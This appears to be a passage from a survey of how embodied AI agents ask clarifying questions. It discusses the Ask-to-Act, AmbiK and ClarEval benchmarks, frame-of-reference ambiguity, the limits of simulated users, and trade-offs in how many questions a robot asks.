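Ask-to-Act doesn't include frame-of-reference problems, so the robot never has to ask questions such as whose left the user means. The robot's questions cover an object's appearance, size and location, where "location" means which piece of furniture the object is on.

AmbiK, the set of kitchen tasks that Ivanova and colleagues used to test KnowNo, also leaves out instructions that depend on an unstated frame of reference. Its scenes list objects without their positions, so "left" would have nothing to refer to. In a typical pair of tasks, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in one and just "a mug" in the other, and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one.

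In 42% of the test's ambiguous tasks, the right choice depends on the user's preferences, such as which mug they want, and the robot should always ask. In the rest, it should mostly rely on common sense, for example to choose a microwave-safe plate, though the researchers are more tolerant of obvious questions about safety.

Ivanova and colleagues considered a separate category for spatial ambiguity but rejected it, because a robot unsure about a place needs clarification just as much as one unsure about an object. This reasoning is reasonable for "put it on the shelf" when there are two shelves. It fits "left" less well, because the robot's list has separate entries for two mugs but not for two readings of "left".

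AmbiK also ignores earlier conversation. If a user says "bring me the ceramic cup" and then "put the cup on the kitchen table", the test still treats the second instruction as ambiguous. This makes methods easier to compare, but a robot tuned to do well on the test might keep asking "whose left?" after the user has already told it.

### Users who never lose patience

Simulated users make these tests cheap and repeatable, but they also make asking look easier than it is, because they answer at once, usually know the answer and never get annoyed. *ClarEval* (2026) is a partial exception, since its scripted users may give incomplete answers or introduce new ambiguities. Scores on these tests can't show whether an agent's questions would lead people to trust it more or to switch it off.

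The studies with real people described earlier give reasons both for and against asking. When a robot was unsure, people preferred that it ask them or take their viewpoint. But in a spoken direction service, the length of the conversation in syllables predicted satisfaction fairly well. A user may therefore welcome a question about whose left they meant but resent being asked repeatedly.

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions of their robot that could ask zero, one, two or four questions more than the minimum without losing points. The versions with a larger allowance succeeded more often but asked more questions, so the researchers suggest letting users pick the version that suits their patience.
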